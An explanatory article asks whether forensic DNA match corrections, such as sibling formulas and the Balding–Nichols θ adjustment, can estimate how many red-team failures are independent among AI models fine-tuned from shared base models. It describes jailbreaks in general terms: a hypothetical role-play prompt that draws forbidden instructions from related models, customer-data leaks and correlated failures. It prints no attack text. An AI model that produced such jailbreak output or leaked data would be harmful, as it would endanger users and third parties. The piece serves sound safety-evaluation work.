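# Can the DNA match correction for relatives count independent failures in AI models that share a base model?

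## DNA matches, red-team findings and the problem of counting relatives

When DNA from a crime scene matches a suspect's, forensic geneticists calculate how likely it is that somebody else would also match. They have to allow for relatives, and to a lesser degree people from the same population, sharing DNA through common ancestors. People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour face a similar problem. Many models are modified copies of a few originals, so one flaw in an original can appear in dozens of copies, and a tester who counts every appearance will report dozens of failures where there may be only one. The question is whether the tester can use the geneticists' correction to work out how many of those failures are independent.

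### What a DNA match is worth

A forensic DNA profile records only a tiny part of a person's DNA. *Forensic DNA analysis* (Nic Daeid, Rafferty and colleagues, 2017), a primer for British courts, describes the usual method. The laboratory looks at a set of positions in the genome, called loci (singular locus), where a short block of DNA letters repeats several times. The number of repeats differs from person to person, and each variant is called an allele, so allele 13 means thirteen repeats. Everyone carries two copies of each locus, one from each parent, which may be the same allele or different ones. A profile is therefore a list of paired numbers, such as 13 and 13 at one locus and 10 and 12 at the next. Most UK laboratories have looked at 16 loci since 2014.

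Two people can share a DNA profile because it leaves out nearly all of the genome. The random match probability is the chance that a person other than the true source has the same profile as the crime sample. Kaye (2025), in *Reference Guide on Human DNA Identification Evidence*, a chapter written for American judges, gives the simplest way to calculate it. If an allele makes up a proportion *p* of all copies at its locus in the population, about *p*² of people have it twice. For two different alleles with proportions *p* and *q*, about 2*pq* of people have one of each, since either parent could have supplied either one. The product rule then multiplies the results for all the loci together, which is valid only if a person's alleles at one locus carry no information about the alleles at another.

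A DNA profile might cover four loci, with two different alleles at each and every allele at a frequency of 10%. The probability of a match at one locus is 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, or one person in fifty. For all four loci it is 0.02⁴, or one in 6.25 million. With 16 loci, the probabilities become so small that UK practice is to report nothing below one in a billion. Nic Daeid and colleagues explain that this is partly because the assumptions behind smaller figures are hard to test.

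The weakness of the primer's definition is that it covers only someone "other than, and unrelated to, the suspect". Kaye lists three ways a suspect who is not the source could still appear to match: the laboratory made an error, a relative left the DNA (kinship), or a stranger with the same profile did (coincidence). The figure of one in 6.25 million covers only coincidence. Suppose the suspect has an untested brother. Full siblings inherit their copies from the same two parents, and at any given locus there is a one-in-four chance that both inherited the same pair. Mostly for that reason, the brother has a 30.5% chance of matching at each locus in the example, compared with 2% for a stranger. His chance of matching at all four loci is about one in 116.

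One brother can contribute more to the probability of a coincidental DNA match than a whole country of strangers. DNA-VIEW's *Realistic matching odds*, a page from the makers of a forensic software package, works through a case in which the conventional match probability, for a stranger, is one in 110 trillion. It then weights the match probability for each kind of person who might have left the DNA by the chance that he did, assuming the suspect did not. A brother gets a weight of one in 4,096, which the page acknowledges is arbitrary. The combined match probability is one in 630 million, and practically all of it comes from the brother, so making the stranger's probability even smaller would barely change the total.

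Geneticists have formulas for particular relatives and a correction, usually written θ, for the more distant relatedness of people from the same subpopulation. *Theta correction*, an entry in the forensic lexicon of the US standards agency NIST, traces the correction to work by Balding and Nichols in 1994.

### Models with parents

AI models can also be related. A developer first trains a large model, called the base model, on an enormous body of text. This step, pretraining, is the expensive part. Other developers then fine-tune the base model, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset, for instance to make a medical assistant or a model that writes in a certain style. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the new model keeps whatever the extra training does not change.

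Fine-tuned models often keep nearly everything from their base model. A low-rank adapter, a popular form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, leaves the base weights fixed and trains only a small add-on. For a base model table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter of rank 8 learns two thin tables with 65,536 numbers in total, and the software adds their product to the original. The adapter has less than half a percent as many numbers as the original table, although a small change to the weights can still make a large change in behaviour.

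Any model fine-tuned from a base model is its descendant, and the base model and all its descendants form a lineage. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped lineages among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. One base model from IBM had 146 derivatives over several generations. Of its eighteen direct children, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations, which store the same weights at lower numerical precision. A tester who collected all eighteen would appear to have eighteen separate models, but most would be barely altered copies of the base model.

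Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails before someone hostile does. With a language model, testers write prompts meant to draw out harmful output, such as instructions for a weapon or somebody's private data. A prompt that gets past a model's training to refuse such requests is a jailbreak. Below, a finding means one observed failure of one model on one test.

Suppose a red team tries the same jailbreak on twenty models and it works on all of them. Assume, for illustration, that any one model had a 10% chance of being vulnerable. If twenty teams had built the models with nothing in common, the product rule would put the chance of all twenty being vulnerable at 0.1²⁰, and the testers would have to conclude that the 10% figure was badly wrong and the jailbreak extraordinarily strong. But if all twenty inherited their response unchanged from one base model, the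 chance is just the 10% chance that the base model had the flaw. Multiplying is a mistake here, as it is with the DNA profiles of brothers, because it treats the agreement of relatives as a series of separate coincidences.

Counting related models as independent is at least as dangerous when the tests go well. Twenty models that share a base model and all resist the jailbreak are not much more reassuring than one. Tieman and Markou (2026) raise the same worry in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* about systems in which models vote or check each other's work. An extra reviewer in such a system adds no protection if it repeats the first one's mistakes.

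### Three meanings of "how many independent failures?"

A hypothetical campaign shows how widely the possible answers can differ. A red team tests thirty models, twenty of them descendants of base model A and ten of base model B. Both base models are chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. A role-play prompt gets forbidden instructions out of all twenty descendants of A and one descendant of B. A second attack, which tries to make the model reveal another customer's data, succeeds on three descendants of A. Three companies had fine-tuned these models separately on the same customer-service transcripts. When the testers try both attacks on the base models, the role-play prompt works on A but not on B, and neither leaks data.

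The thirty descendants have produced 24 findings. How many independent failures is that?

How much the campaign teaches the team about models in general depends on the effective number of models tested, which is the number of independent models that would carry as much information as the related ones. This number is a property of the sample, and nobody can read it off the list of findings. Thirty models may count as only about two if fine-tuning hardly changes how a model responds to attacks, or as thirty if fine-tuning changes the response completely. Geneticists know this problem from ordinary sampling. Weir and Goudet (2026), in *Allelic association analyses*, point out that unrecognised shared descent leaves a sample with fewer independent copies of an allele than its size suggests.

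An engineer who has to repair the damage cares more about how many times each failure arose. An appearance of a failure counts as an independent origin if the model did not inherit it from an ancestor already counted. On the simplest reading of the campaign, there are five origins. The role-play weakness has two, one in A and one in the odd descendant of B. The data leak has three, because A does not leak and each company's fine-tuning introduced the fault afresh. The three leaks are independent only in the sense that none was inherited from another. They have an obvious common cause in the transcripts, so a statistician would not treat them as three unconnected events.

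Testers can also count distinct failure modes. A failure mode is a class of findings that testers judge to be the same kind of failure under a stated rule. The campaign turned up two, but whoever decides whether to continue testing would want to know how many exist, including those no prompt has yet triggered. That number depends heavily on the rule. For example, one set of 1,212 jailbreak prompts in HarmBench, a public benchmark, combines 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests. If a model failed on every prompt, a tester could justify reporting 1,212, 300 or 91 failure modes.

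One campaign therefore yields 24 findings, five origins, two observed failure modes and an effective number somewhere below thirty. The genetic correction uses the probability that two related individuals match, so it is closest to the effective number, but it has no term for unobserved kinds of failure.

### Descent and likeness

Counting origins only makes sense if one can tell an inherited failure from one that merely looks the same. Geneticists call two copies of an allele identical by descent if both were inherited from one ancestor's copy. They call them identical by state if they match, whether or not they share that origin. Two strangers who both carry allele 13 may have got it from separate mutations.

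In practice, the number of alleles two people share can be a poor guide to whether they are related. *Policy implications for familial searching*, an article on how police look for an offender's relatives in DNA databases, describes a method that just counts matching alleles out of 26, two at each of 13 loci. A parent and child must share at least one allele at every locus (mutations aside), but they need not share more, so a true father can score as low as 13. California's software at the time kept only candidates with 15 or more, so it could drop the father and keep a stranger whose alleles happened to be common. The pattern of matches is better evidence of kinship than the count. Temple and Thompson (2025) note in *Identity-by-descent segments in large samples* that a long unbroken stretch of shared alleles probably comes from a recent common ancestor.

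The family tree of AI models is often public, while few forensic geneticists have such a record. But knowing that two models are siblings does not establish that they inherited a particular trait. Laufer and colleagues compared models by their metadata (labels such as licence, language and task) and found that siblings were on average more alike than parent and child. If traits were simply copied with random changes, siblings would be less alike than parent and child, because each sibling would drift from the parent separately. Siblings are probably more alike because developers tend to make the same changes, giving them shared labels that the parent never had. The study compared labels rather than failures, but failures could converge in the same way, as the three data leaks did.

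Unrelated models can agree too, because nearly all models fail certain tests. In a multiple-choice exam, one wrong option may be so plausible that most models pick it. Tieman and Markou allow for this in their comparison of 38 models. For each pair, they use the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers coincide anyway, then measure how far the pair exceeds that level.

All human beings are related if you go back far enough, so identity by descent has no absolute value. Weir and Goudet's first recommendation is that geneticists state what they are measuring relatedness against. This is usually a reference population, a wider group whose members count as unrelated by convention. Models need a reference population too, and the choice is not obvious. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave many small models the same safety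 training and correlated their failure rates prompt by prompt. Pairs built on one pretraining run correlated at 0.984, pairs from separate runs on the same data at 0.811, and pairs from runs on different data at 0.779. Whether 0.811 indicates kinship depends on the reference population. Compared with models trained on different data, a pair that shares data is very slightly related. If the reference population is instead separately trained models on the same data, 0.811 is the background level, and only the excess above it points to common descent.

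Literature searches up to early December 2026 found no published study that applies the DNA match correction to red-team results. The closest work, by Chang and colleagues, borrows the comparison of identical twins with less closely related pairs from genetics, but doesn't use match probabilities. Anyone who wants a corrected count of red-team failures therefore has to derive it from the forensic formulas and check at each step whether models meet the conditions that make those formulas work for people.

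## How match probabilities are adjusted for relatives and shared ancestry

Every forensic match formula gives the probability that another person has the profile, given that the suspect has it. In the course notes *Evaluating DNA evidence*, Balding (2016) objects to calling a profile's population frequency a match probability, because a match involves two people and a frequency only one. The two numbers are equal for people who share no ancestry with the suspect. For people who do, the match probability is nearly always higher, because the suspect's alleles give information about theirs.

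### Relatives whose place in the family is known

Suppose the suspect has two different alleles at a locus, A and B, with population frequencies *p* and *q*, and he has an untested brother. Each parent passed one of their two copies to each son, and the chance that a given parent passed the same copy to both is 1/2. So the brothers share both copies by descent with probability 1/4, exactly one with probability 1/2, and neither with probability 1/4.

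If they share both copies, the brother is certain to match. If they share one, it is equally likely to be the A or the B, and the brother's other copy, which is in effect a random draw from the population, has to be the missing allele. That happens with probability *q* or *p*, so (*p* + *q*)/2 on average. If they share neither, the brother matches with probability 2*pq*, like any stranger. Weighting the three cases and adding them gives the full-sibling formula:

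1/4 + 1/2 × (*p* + *q*)/2 + 1/4 × 2*pq* = (1 + *p* + *q* + 2*pq*)/4

For a homozygote, who has two copies of the same allele, the same reasoning gives (1 + *p*)²/4. Rare alleles do much less to rule out a brother than a stranger, because as A and B get rarer, a stranger's probability of matching falls towards zero, but a brother's never falls below a quarter.

For other relatives, only the weights change. A parent and child always share exactly one copy by descent, so the match probability at this locus is (*p* + *q*)/2. Half-siblings share one copy half the time, and first cousins share one a quarter of the time. Neither pair can share two copies unless there is inbreeding in the family.

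The average amount of genetic sharing between close relatives is not enough to determine their match probability. Geneticists measure this sharing with the kinship coefficient, the probability that two alleles, one drawn at random from each person, are identical by descent. The National Research Council's *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence* (1996), which later settled American practice, gives a coefficient of 1/4 both for parent and child and for full siblings. Yet if both alleles at a locus have a frequency of 10%, a parent matches there with probability 0.1 and a sibling with probability 0.305. The sibling's probability is higher because a match requires both alleles to agree, and siblings can inherit the same pair from their parents, while a parent passes only one allele to a child.

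### Shared ancestry that nobody has recorded

Most people who might have left a stain at a crime scene are not known relatives of the suspect. But many may come from the same town or religious community as the suspect, and members of such groups tend to marry each other. The group's allele frequencies then diverge from those of the wider population through genetic drift, because each generation inherits a finite, partly random sample of the previous generation's alleles.

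The coancestry coefficient θ measures shared ancestry within a subpopulation as the probability that two alleles drawn from it are identical by descent, relative to a stated reference population. Balding, who writes θ as *F*ST, also relates it to variation in allele frequencies. If an allele has an average frequency *p* across subpopulations, the variance of its frequency among them is θ*p*(1 − *p*). For an allele with an average frequency of 10% and a θ of 0.03, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points. The allele might have a frequency of 5% in one village and 15% in another, and an analyst with only a national database cannot tell which village has which frequency.

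David Balding and Richard Nichols published a way round this in 1994. Suppose the analyst has seen *n* alleles from the subpopulation and *m* of them were A. The probability that the next one is also A is

(*m*θ + (1 − θ)*p*) / (1 + (*n* − 1)θ)

where *p* is the frequency of A in the reference population. Before the analyst has seen anything, this is just *p*. After one A, it is θ + (1 − θ)*p*: either the second allele is a copy of the first by descent, with probability θ, or it is a fresh draw. Each further A raises the probability again. With *p* = 0.1 and θ = 0.03, it goes from 0.1 to 0.127, then 0.152, then 0.176.

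One way to understand the rise is that the alleles may be copies from a common ancestor. The other is that every A is evidence that A is common in this particular subpopulation. Cowell (2015), in *Combining allele frequency uncertainty and population substructure corrections in forensic DNA calculations*, makes the second reading precise. Dividing the formula's numerator and denominator by θ gives (*m* + φ*p*)/(*n* + φ), where φ is (1 − θ)/θ. This is equivalent to starting with φ imaginary alleles in the reference proportions and adding the real ones. For θ = 0.03, φ is about 32, and for θ = 0.01 it is 99. The same formula applies when the analyst knows the allele frequencies only from a database of φ alleles, so a θ of 0.01 corresponds to as much uncertainty about the subpopulation as a sample of 99 alleles would leave.

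The match formulas follow in two steps. Say the suspect is a homozygote, AA, and the other man comes from the same subpopulation but is not a close relative. The analyst has already seen two alleles, both A. The other man's first allele is A with probability (2θ + (1 − θ)*p*)/(1 + θ). Now there are three alleles, all A, so his second is A with probability (3θ + (1 − θ)*p*)/(1 + 2θ). The match probability is the product:

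(2θ + (1 − θ)*p*)(3θ + (1 − θ)*p*) / ((1 + θ)(1 + 2θ))

If the suspect is AB, the analyst has seen one of each. The next allele is A with probability (θ + (1 − θ)*p*)/(1 + θ), and the one after that is B with probability (θ + (1 − θ)*q*)/(1 + 2θ). Since the other man could also have received them in the opposite order, the result doubles:

2(θ + (1 − θ)*p*)(θ + (1 − θ)*q*) / ((1 + θ)(1 + 2θ))

Setting θ to zero brings back *p*² and 2*pq*, the ordinary product-rule figures.

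The correction has a larger effect when the alleles are rarer. With two alleles at 1% each and θ = 0.03, the heterozygote match probability rises from 0.0002 to 0.0029, about fourteenfold. For a homozygote with one such allele, it rises about 64-fold. With two alleles at 50% each, it falls slightly, from 0.5 to 0.486. A larger θ therefore doesn't always favour the defendant, although it nearly always does with real profiles. Cowell compared the uncorrected and corrected probabilities of every possible pair of genotypes for two people at one locus, using a database of 604 alleles from white Americans and a θ of 0.02. In the worst case, the uncorrected probability was about one ten-thousandth of the corrected one.

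### Strangers, neighbours and brothers over twenty loci

The table below applies these formulas to a profile with two different alleles at every locus, each at a frequency of 10%.

| Other possible source | Match at one locus | Match at 20 loci |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger, product rule | 0.020 | 1 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| Same subpopulation, θ = 0.01 | 0.0231 | 1.8 × 10⁻³³ |
| Same subpopulation, θ = 0.03 | 0.0295 | 2.6 × 10⁻³¹ |
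| First cousin | 0.040 | 1 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Half-sibling | 0.060 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Parent or child | 0.100 | 1 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Full sibling | 0.305 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

At a single locus, a θ of 0.03 raises the match probability by about half. Over twenty loci, that compounds to a factor of roughly 2,500. The probability in the bottom row is higher still, by a further factor of about 10²⁰. θ corrects for distant relatedness, and every value that forensic scientists use has a far smaller effect than a brother does.

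Raising θ to 0.25, the siblings' kinship coefficient, still gives a match probability of only 0.113 per locus instead of 0.305. The sampling formula assumes that relatedness is spread across all the alleles in a group, and it has no term for two people inheriting the same pair from the same parents. Balding handles a brother from the suspect's own subpopulation by keeping the three sibling weights and using θ only for the copies that the brothers did not share through their parents. With θ = 0.03, this raises the sibling match probability only from 0.305 to 0.319.

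The National Research Council's committee thought other writers had exaggerated the practical importance of unknown relatives, the most likely of whom is a half-brother by the same father. The arithmetic for a half-brother mostly supports the committee. On a four-locus profile like the one in the table, his chance of matching is about 0.00001, while a million strangers would produce 0.16 matches on average.

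A full brother is much more likely to match than an unrelated person, as the DNA-VIEW case showed. Over twenty loci, his chance of matching is far higher than the combined chance for all eight billion people alive, even if they all belonged to the suspect's subpopulation. The committee recommended testing any relative who might be the source, and using the formulas only when testing is impossible.

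### What θ takes for granted

The sampling formula assumes a simple history in which subpopulations split from one reference population and drifted apart by chance, and the members of each now mate more or less at random with one another. It also assumes that the two men in the calculation come from the same subpopulation, that neither is inbred, and that natural selection plays no part. The assumption about selection is one reason forensic geneticists prefer loci with no known function.

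Real populations also exchange migrants and acquire mutations. The National Research Council's committee compared formulas from several models, including pure drift, drift with mutation and drift with migration, and found that they agree closely when θ is below about 0.02. None of the models was quite right for the markers then in use, whose repeat lengths tend to change in small steps. The agreement is reassuring for human populations, but the formulas may not agree for groups whose members are much more closely related. As θ approaches 1, the match probability approaches 1 for homozygotes and 1/3 for heterozygotes, whatever the allele frequencies.

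Analysts also use one θ for every locus and every pair of alleles. The committee acknowledged that this has no justification in population genetics and that the true value probably differs between pairs of alleles. It therefore chose a θ larger than most of the true values are likely to be. This protects defendants, but it makes θ partly a safety margin as well as a measurement.

After correcting each locus, analysts still multiply across loci, which can seem to bring back the independence assumption they set out to repair. Balding defends this step by arguing that independence depends on what one already knows. Without a correction, an allele that is common among Italians suggests that the man carrying it is Italian, which changes the odds at every other locus. Once the calculation assumes that the other man belongs to the suspect's subpopulation, the first locus adds little information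 about his group, and the remaining loci are close to independent.

When two populations mix, random mating also weakens any association between alleles on different chromosomes, halving it each generation. In the committee's example of an imaginary half-Swiss, half-Spanish population, one pair of alleles began 4% more common together than the product rule predicts. Two generations later the excess was about 1%. This example does not show how well independence holds in real databases.

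The argument needs a good value for θ, because an error in θ affects every locus in the same direction. If θ is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03, the match probability for all twenty loci in the table averages about 1.3 × 10⁻³¹ across the two values, five times the result from using the middle value, 0.02. When many terms are multiplied together, the larger values of θ dominate the average, which Balding gives as one reason to choose a θ towards the top of the plausible range.

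### The dispute of the early 1990s

When American courts first heard DNA evidence, none of this was standard. Laboratories typically tested three to five loci using an older kind of marker called a VNTR, a long repeated stretch of DNA whose length is measured by the position of a band on a gel. They applied the product rule to frequencies from broad racial databases. In one Manhattan murder investigation, different methods gave match probabilities for the same evidence ranging from one in 500 to one in 739 billion.

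In December 1991 *Science* published both sides of the argument. Lewontin and Hartl (1991), in *Population genetics in forensic DNA typing*, warned that multiplying could lead to serious errors, because ethnic subgroups within the major racial categories differ genetically and marriage within the group keeps them different. They thought the procedure could be valid only with extensive sampling of these subgroups. Chakraborty and Kidd (1991), in *Utility of DNA Typing in Forensic Work*, replied that a court needs a meaningful estimate of a profile's frequency rather than the exact value, and that geneticists should judge the method by that standard.

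The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had already set up a committee on DNA evidence, which reported in 1992. Its statistical chapter, *DNA Typing*, uses an example to show why multiplying frequencies can mislead. If one European in ten is blond, one in ten has blue eyes and one in ten has fair skin, more than one in a thousand will have all three, because the traits occur together in Nordic people. Alleles could cluster in the same way. An allele with a frequency of 1% in the general population might have a frequency of 20% in some subgroup, where one person in 25 would then be homozygous for it, rather than one in 10,000.

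Tests of VNTR databases had found no sign that alleles were associated, within or between loci, which supported the defenders of the product rule. But the 1992 committee pointed out that such tests are weak, so finding no association was poor evidence that there were no subgroups. It imagined a population that is nine-tenths one group and one-tenth another, with an allele at 50% in the first and 90% in the second. Detecting the difference from genotypes in the whole population would take a sample of nearly 1,200 people, while sampling the two groups separately would take only 22.

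Some of the evidence on the other side was also unreliable, because the laboratory method could make people look homozygous when they were not. A single band on the gel can mean that a person has the same allele twice, or that a second band was hidden. Early VNTR data had contained far too many apparent homozygotes, which is also what a population divided into separate groups would produce, and the geneticist Eric Lander had written of "spectacular deviations" from the expected proportions. When researchers allowed for hidden bands, the excess disappeared.

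The 1992 committee decided not to rule on how much subdivision there was. It proposed the ceiling principle, a method meant to be safe either way. Researchers would sample 100 people from each of 15 to 20 fairly uniform populations around the world. For each allele, the analyst would take the highest frequency in any of them, or 5% if that was higher, and multiply as before. The committee reasoned that the product could not overstate the evidence if no subgroup had a higher frequency than the one used. In its example, with two loci and ceilings of 11%, 10%, 5% and 15%, the match probability is about one in 3,000.

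Nobody carried out the sampling, so courts used the interim ceiling principle instead. For each allele, it used the highest upper 95% confidence limit on the frequency among at least three racial groups, or 10% if that was higher. With four heterozygous loci, the smallest match probability it could produce was one in 6.25 million.

Critics objected that the method's 10% floor was arbitrary. They also objected that it multiplied several confidence limits together, which has no statistical justification, although taking a confidence limit for one frequency is standard practice. The method also ignored the tools that population geneticists had long used for subdivided populations. The 1992 committee had told laboratories to apply the method only to loci that passed tests for independence, even though it was meant to cope with failures of independence. Small databases are the least likely to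 fail such a test, so an analyst following that instruction could end up discarding the loci with the best data.

### The settlement of 1996

In April 1993 the director of the FBI, William Sessions, asked the National Research Council for a second study. The new committee, led by the geneticist James Crow, reported in 1996. By then, much more data from separate ethnic groups showed that groups within the same race differed less than races differed from each other. The 1992 committee had based the opposite view on a single 1972 study by Lewontin. The new committee concluded that courts could abandon both ceiling principles.

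Crow's committee kept the product rule with a small adjustment. For loci where the laboratory can identify both alleles with certainty, heterozygotes stay at 2*pq*, and homozygotes go from *p*² to *p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)θ. The committee recommended a θ of 0.01 for the general US population and suggested 0.03 for small, isolated ones. It left the heterozygote formula alone because 2*pq* is already slightly too high in a subdivided population, which favours the defendant. A person's parents tend to come from the same subgroup, so their alleles are more often alike and heterozygotes are rarer in the population as a whole than 2*pq* predicts.

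That reasoning concerns how common a profile is, whereas Balding and Nichols were asking about a match between two people. At one locus of the worked example, with θ = 0.03, the frequency of the AB genotype in the whole population falls from 0.020 to 0.0194. But for two members of the same subpopulation, the chance that the second is AB when the first is AB rises to 0.0295. Balding and Nichols argued that analysts should routinely assume shared ancestry, even without evidence that the suspect and the true source came from the same group. The committee called that "unnecessarily conservative". It reserved their formulas for cases where there is good reason to think the two came from the same group, for instance when every plausible suspect comes from the same small, isolated town and there are no separate frequencies for that town.

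The committee calculated the match probability for a four-locus VNTR profile by several methods. When all four loci were heterozygous, the product rule with frequencies for white Americans gave one in 379 million. The Balding–Nichols formula gave one in 120 million with a θ of 0.01 and one in 20 million with a θ of 0.03, and the interim ceiling principle gave one in 2.7 million. When one locus was homozygous, the product rule gave one in 1.8 billion and the Balding–Nichols formula with a θ of 0.03 gave one in 25 million, a 73-fold difference. Any of these results is strong evidence against a single suspect who also has a motive and no alibi. The choice of method matters more when the profile is partial or when a great many other people could have left the DNA.

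Twenty years later, Balding still recommended the stricter course. Published estimates of θ for white subpopulations are typically below 1%, but he suggested 2% in British cases where both men are white, perhaps 3% within the larger minorities, and possibly 5% for some small ones. He went higher partly out of caution and partly because published estimates measure how far subpopulations vary around their own average, while a court needs to know how far the relevant group differs from the laboratory's database. Cowell gives the usual forensic range as 1% to 3%.

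Balding's argument is logically stronger, since a match probability should depend on both people. The committee objected that in most cases nobody knows whether the other person shares the suspect's ancestry. That doubt does not arise for a tester whose models all come from one documented base model.

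## What DNA databases show, and markers the adjustment does not fit

The match formulas need a value for θ, which analysts can't estimate from a single population. If 15% of the alleles at some locus in a village are of one type, the villagers may have inherited them from a few shared ancestors, or the allele may be just as common everywhere else. Large collections of DNA profiles provide the data from other populations needed to tell which. They also contain enough pairs of people for analysts to check whether the corrected formulas predict the right number of matches.

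### Estimating θ from matches within and between populations

For the widest survey so far, Buckleton, Curran and colleagues (2016), in *Population-specific FST values for forensic STR markers*, collected allele frequencies from 250 papers, covering 446 populations and 494,473 people at up to 24 loci. They calculated how often two alleles match when both come from the same population, and how often they match when they come from two different populations. Averaging each figure over all the populations, or pairs of populations, gives

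θ = (matching within − matching between) / (1 − matching between)

If alleles match 22% of the time within villages and 20% of the time between them, θ is 0.02/0.8, or 0.025.

The formula works because it cancels an unknown, *H*, the probability that two alleles differ when they are not identical by descent. If a proportion *a* of pairs within populations and a proportion *b* of pairs between populations are identical by descent, the alleles differ with probability *H*(1 − *a*) within populations and *H*(1 − *b*) between them. Dividing the first by the second removes *H*, and subtracting the result from one leaves (*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). The estimate therefore measures how much more common shared descent is within populations than between them. The data do not determine *a* or *b* separately. At some loci the estimate is negative, because alleles match less often within populations than between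 them.

Buckleton and colleagues calculated θ twice for each group of populations, first taking the between-population figure from other populations in the same group, then from all the populations in the survey.

| Group | θ relative to the same group | θ relative to the world |
|---|---|---|
| African | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Australian Aboriginal | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Asian | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Caucasian | 0.007 | 0.019 |
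| Hispanic | 0.008 | 0.026 |
| Indian and Pakistani | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Native American | 0.037 | 0.080 |
| Inuit | 0.020 | 0.105 |
| Polynesian | 0.011 | 0.027 |

The Inuit value is five times as large when measured against the world as when measured against other Inuit populations. Inuit populations resemble one another closely, so two people from the same one are only slightly more alike genetically than two people from different ones. For African populations, the value is smaller when measured against the world, because they differ from each other more than populations worldwide do on average.

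*The rarity of DNA profiles* (Weir, 2007) describes an extreme case, a large community in which everyone is a first cousin of everyone else and people pair off at random. The two alleles of a child born there are related from an outsider's perspective, with a θ of 1/16, but independent within the community, where θ is zero. The same would be true of twenty AI models fine-tuned from one base model. They are close relatives compared with all public models, but within the set, no pair is more closely related than any other.

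The choice can greatly change the match probability for a whole profile. With every allele at a frequency of 10%, as in the earlier example, the smaller Inuit value gives a match probability of 0.026 at one locus and the larger gives 0.057. Over twenty loci the two results differ by a factor of nearly five million. In practice, a laboratory that changed its reference population would also have to change its allele frequencies, because a θ measured against the world is correct only when used with worldwide frequencies. Weir and Goudet show that changing the reference does not change the order of such estimates, provided that every group is compared with the same one. In the table's first column each group has its own reference, so Native Americans can have the highest value there while the Inuit have the highest in the second.

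Buckleton and colleagues concluded that the θ values in forensic use lacked the safety margin often attributed to them. For most groups, the median population had a θ of roughly 0.01 to 0.03, the range laboratories were already using. A laboratory that wanted an upper limit instead of a typical value would need about 0.05, and more than 0.10 for Native American and Inuit populations. Steele, Syndercombe Court and Balding (2014), in *Worldwide FST Estimates Relative to Five Continental-Scale Populations*, had found low values overall, and British practice could reasonably use their figure of 0.03. Buckleton and colleagues broadly agreed, as long as the allele frequencies come from the right group, although they often found higher values for individual Asian populations. According to *Population Genetic Data for 23 STR Loci of the Pech Ethnic Group* (2026), forensic laboratories in Honduras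 apply a θ of 0.01 to everybody, regardless of group.

### Comparing everyone with everyone

A database of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair is a small test of the formulas. Weir (2004), in *Matching and Partially-Matching DNA Profiles*, compared every pair of profiles in a database and counted how many matched at each locus. He then calculated the expected number of matches for various values of θ by adding up the match probabilities of all possible genotypes.

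Weir first used FBI samples of African American, white and Hispanic people, with between 15,576 and 20,301 pairs in each. The product rule came close, but nearly half the time it predicted fewer matches than there were. A θ of 0.01 fixed this at almost every locus. He then used 109 million pairs from Australia, from a mix of Aboriginal, Asian, white and Maori people with profiles at nine loci. At one locus, 12.50 million pairs matched, compared with predictions of 12.35 million from the product rule and 12.94 million with a θ of 0.01. The product rule predicted too few matches at three of the nine loci, and a θ of 0.005 was enough to correct all three. At single loci, the usual correction therefore tends to predict too many matches rather than too few.

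Several pairs in the Australian data at first matched at all nine loci, but all of them were either identical twins or one person whom two agencies had profiled. Testers of AI models can similarly mistake one model for two when the same weights circulate under different names. The only pair that matched at eight loci was a father and son. Thirteen pairs matched at seven loci, compared with about seven pairs expected, but Weir could not tell whether they were relatives, because several such pairs also appeared when he simulated unrelated people. The pattern of matches did not settle kinship either. Among pairs who matched at four loci, shared one allele at a fifth and shared none at the other four, a standard likelihood calculation favoured their being siblings 81% of the time, and did so about as often for simulated unrelated people.

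Arizona's offender database caused much more alarm. In 2001 Kathryn Troyer and colleagues at the state's laboratory reported two people who matched at nine of the 13 loci then standard in the United States. One was white and the other African American, and the estimated probability of the shared nine-locus profile was one in 754 million. A defence lawyer came across the report, and a court ordered a search of all 65,493 profiles. *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies* (Mueller, 2008) reports that the search found 122 pairs matching at nine loci, 20 at ten, one at eleven and one at twelve. According to Law Officer's *The DNA Database Problem*, the two people in each of the eleven- and twelve-locus pairs were full siblings.

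The matches in Arizona's database are much less surprising given the number of pairs it contains. In a room of 23 people, it is more likely than not that two share a birthday, because 23 people make 253 pairs. Arizona's 65,493 profiles make 2,144,633,778 pairs. Weir calculated that if every nine-locus profile had a probability of one in 754 million, the chance of at least one match in the database would be about 94%. That figure is too low for the Arizona search, which accepted a match at any nine of the 13 loci, and there are 715 ways to choose nine. A match between a crime sample and one named suspect involves a single comparison, so these calculations do not weaken it. For complete 13-locus profiles, with a θ of 0.03, Weir put the chance of any match among all two billion pairs at one in 20,000.

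The same arithmetic applies to searching a large collection of AI models for pairs that fail alike. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models. Those models form about 1.7 trillion pairs, so some unrelated models would agree on a long list of unusual failures by chance alone.

The number of pairs does not fully explain the Arizona matches. The statistician James Curran argued in 2010, as quoted in University of Washington lecture slides, that population genetics predicts these matches and that they strengthen the models used in DNA identification. But Mueller had already found the matches hard to reproduce in simulated databases of the same size, with five ethnic groups in roughly the proportions of Arizona's prison population. With no relatives or subpopulations, the databases contained on average 100 nine-locus matches, near the observed 122, but only about four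 ten-locus matches instead of 20. Raising θ to 0.03 gave 154 nine-locus matches and six ten-locus matches. Adding siblings alone also produced too many nine-locus matches before it produced enough ten-locus ones. Only a narrow range of sibling and subpopulation combinations fitted both counts. An offender database might well contain many brothers, but Mueller could not check, because officials were refusing to release even anonymous profiles.

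Mueller also found a problem with applying the correction to whole databases. With a θ of 0.03, Weir's formulas correctly predict the 20 ten-locus matches in Arizona, but they predict 538 nine-locus matches, more than four times the actual number. The formulas assume that both people come from the same subpopulation, which may be suitable for a suspect and an unknown culprit but is false for most pairs in a database.

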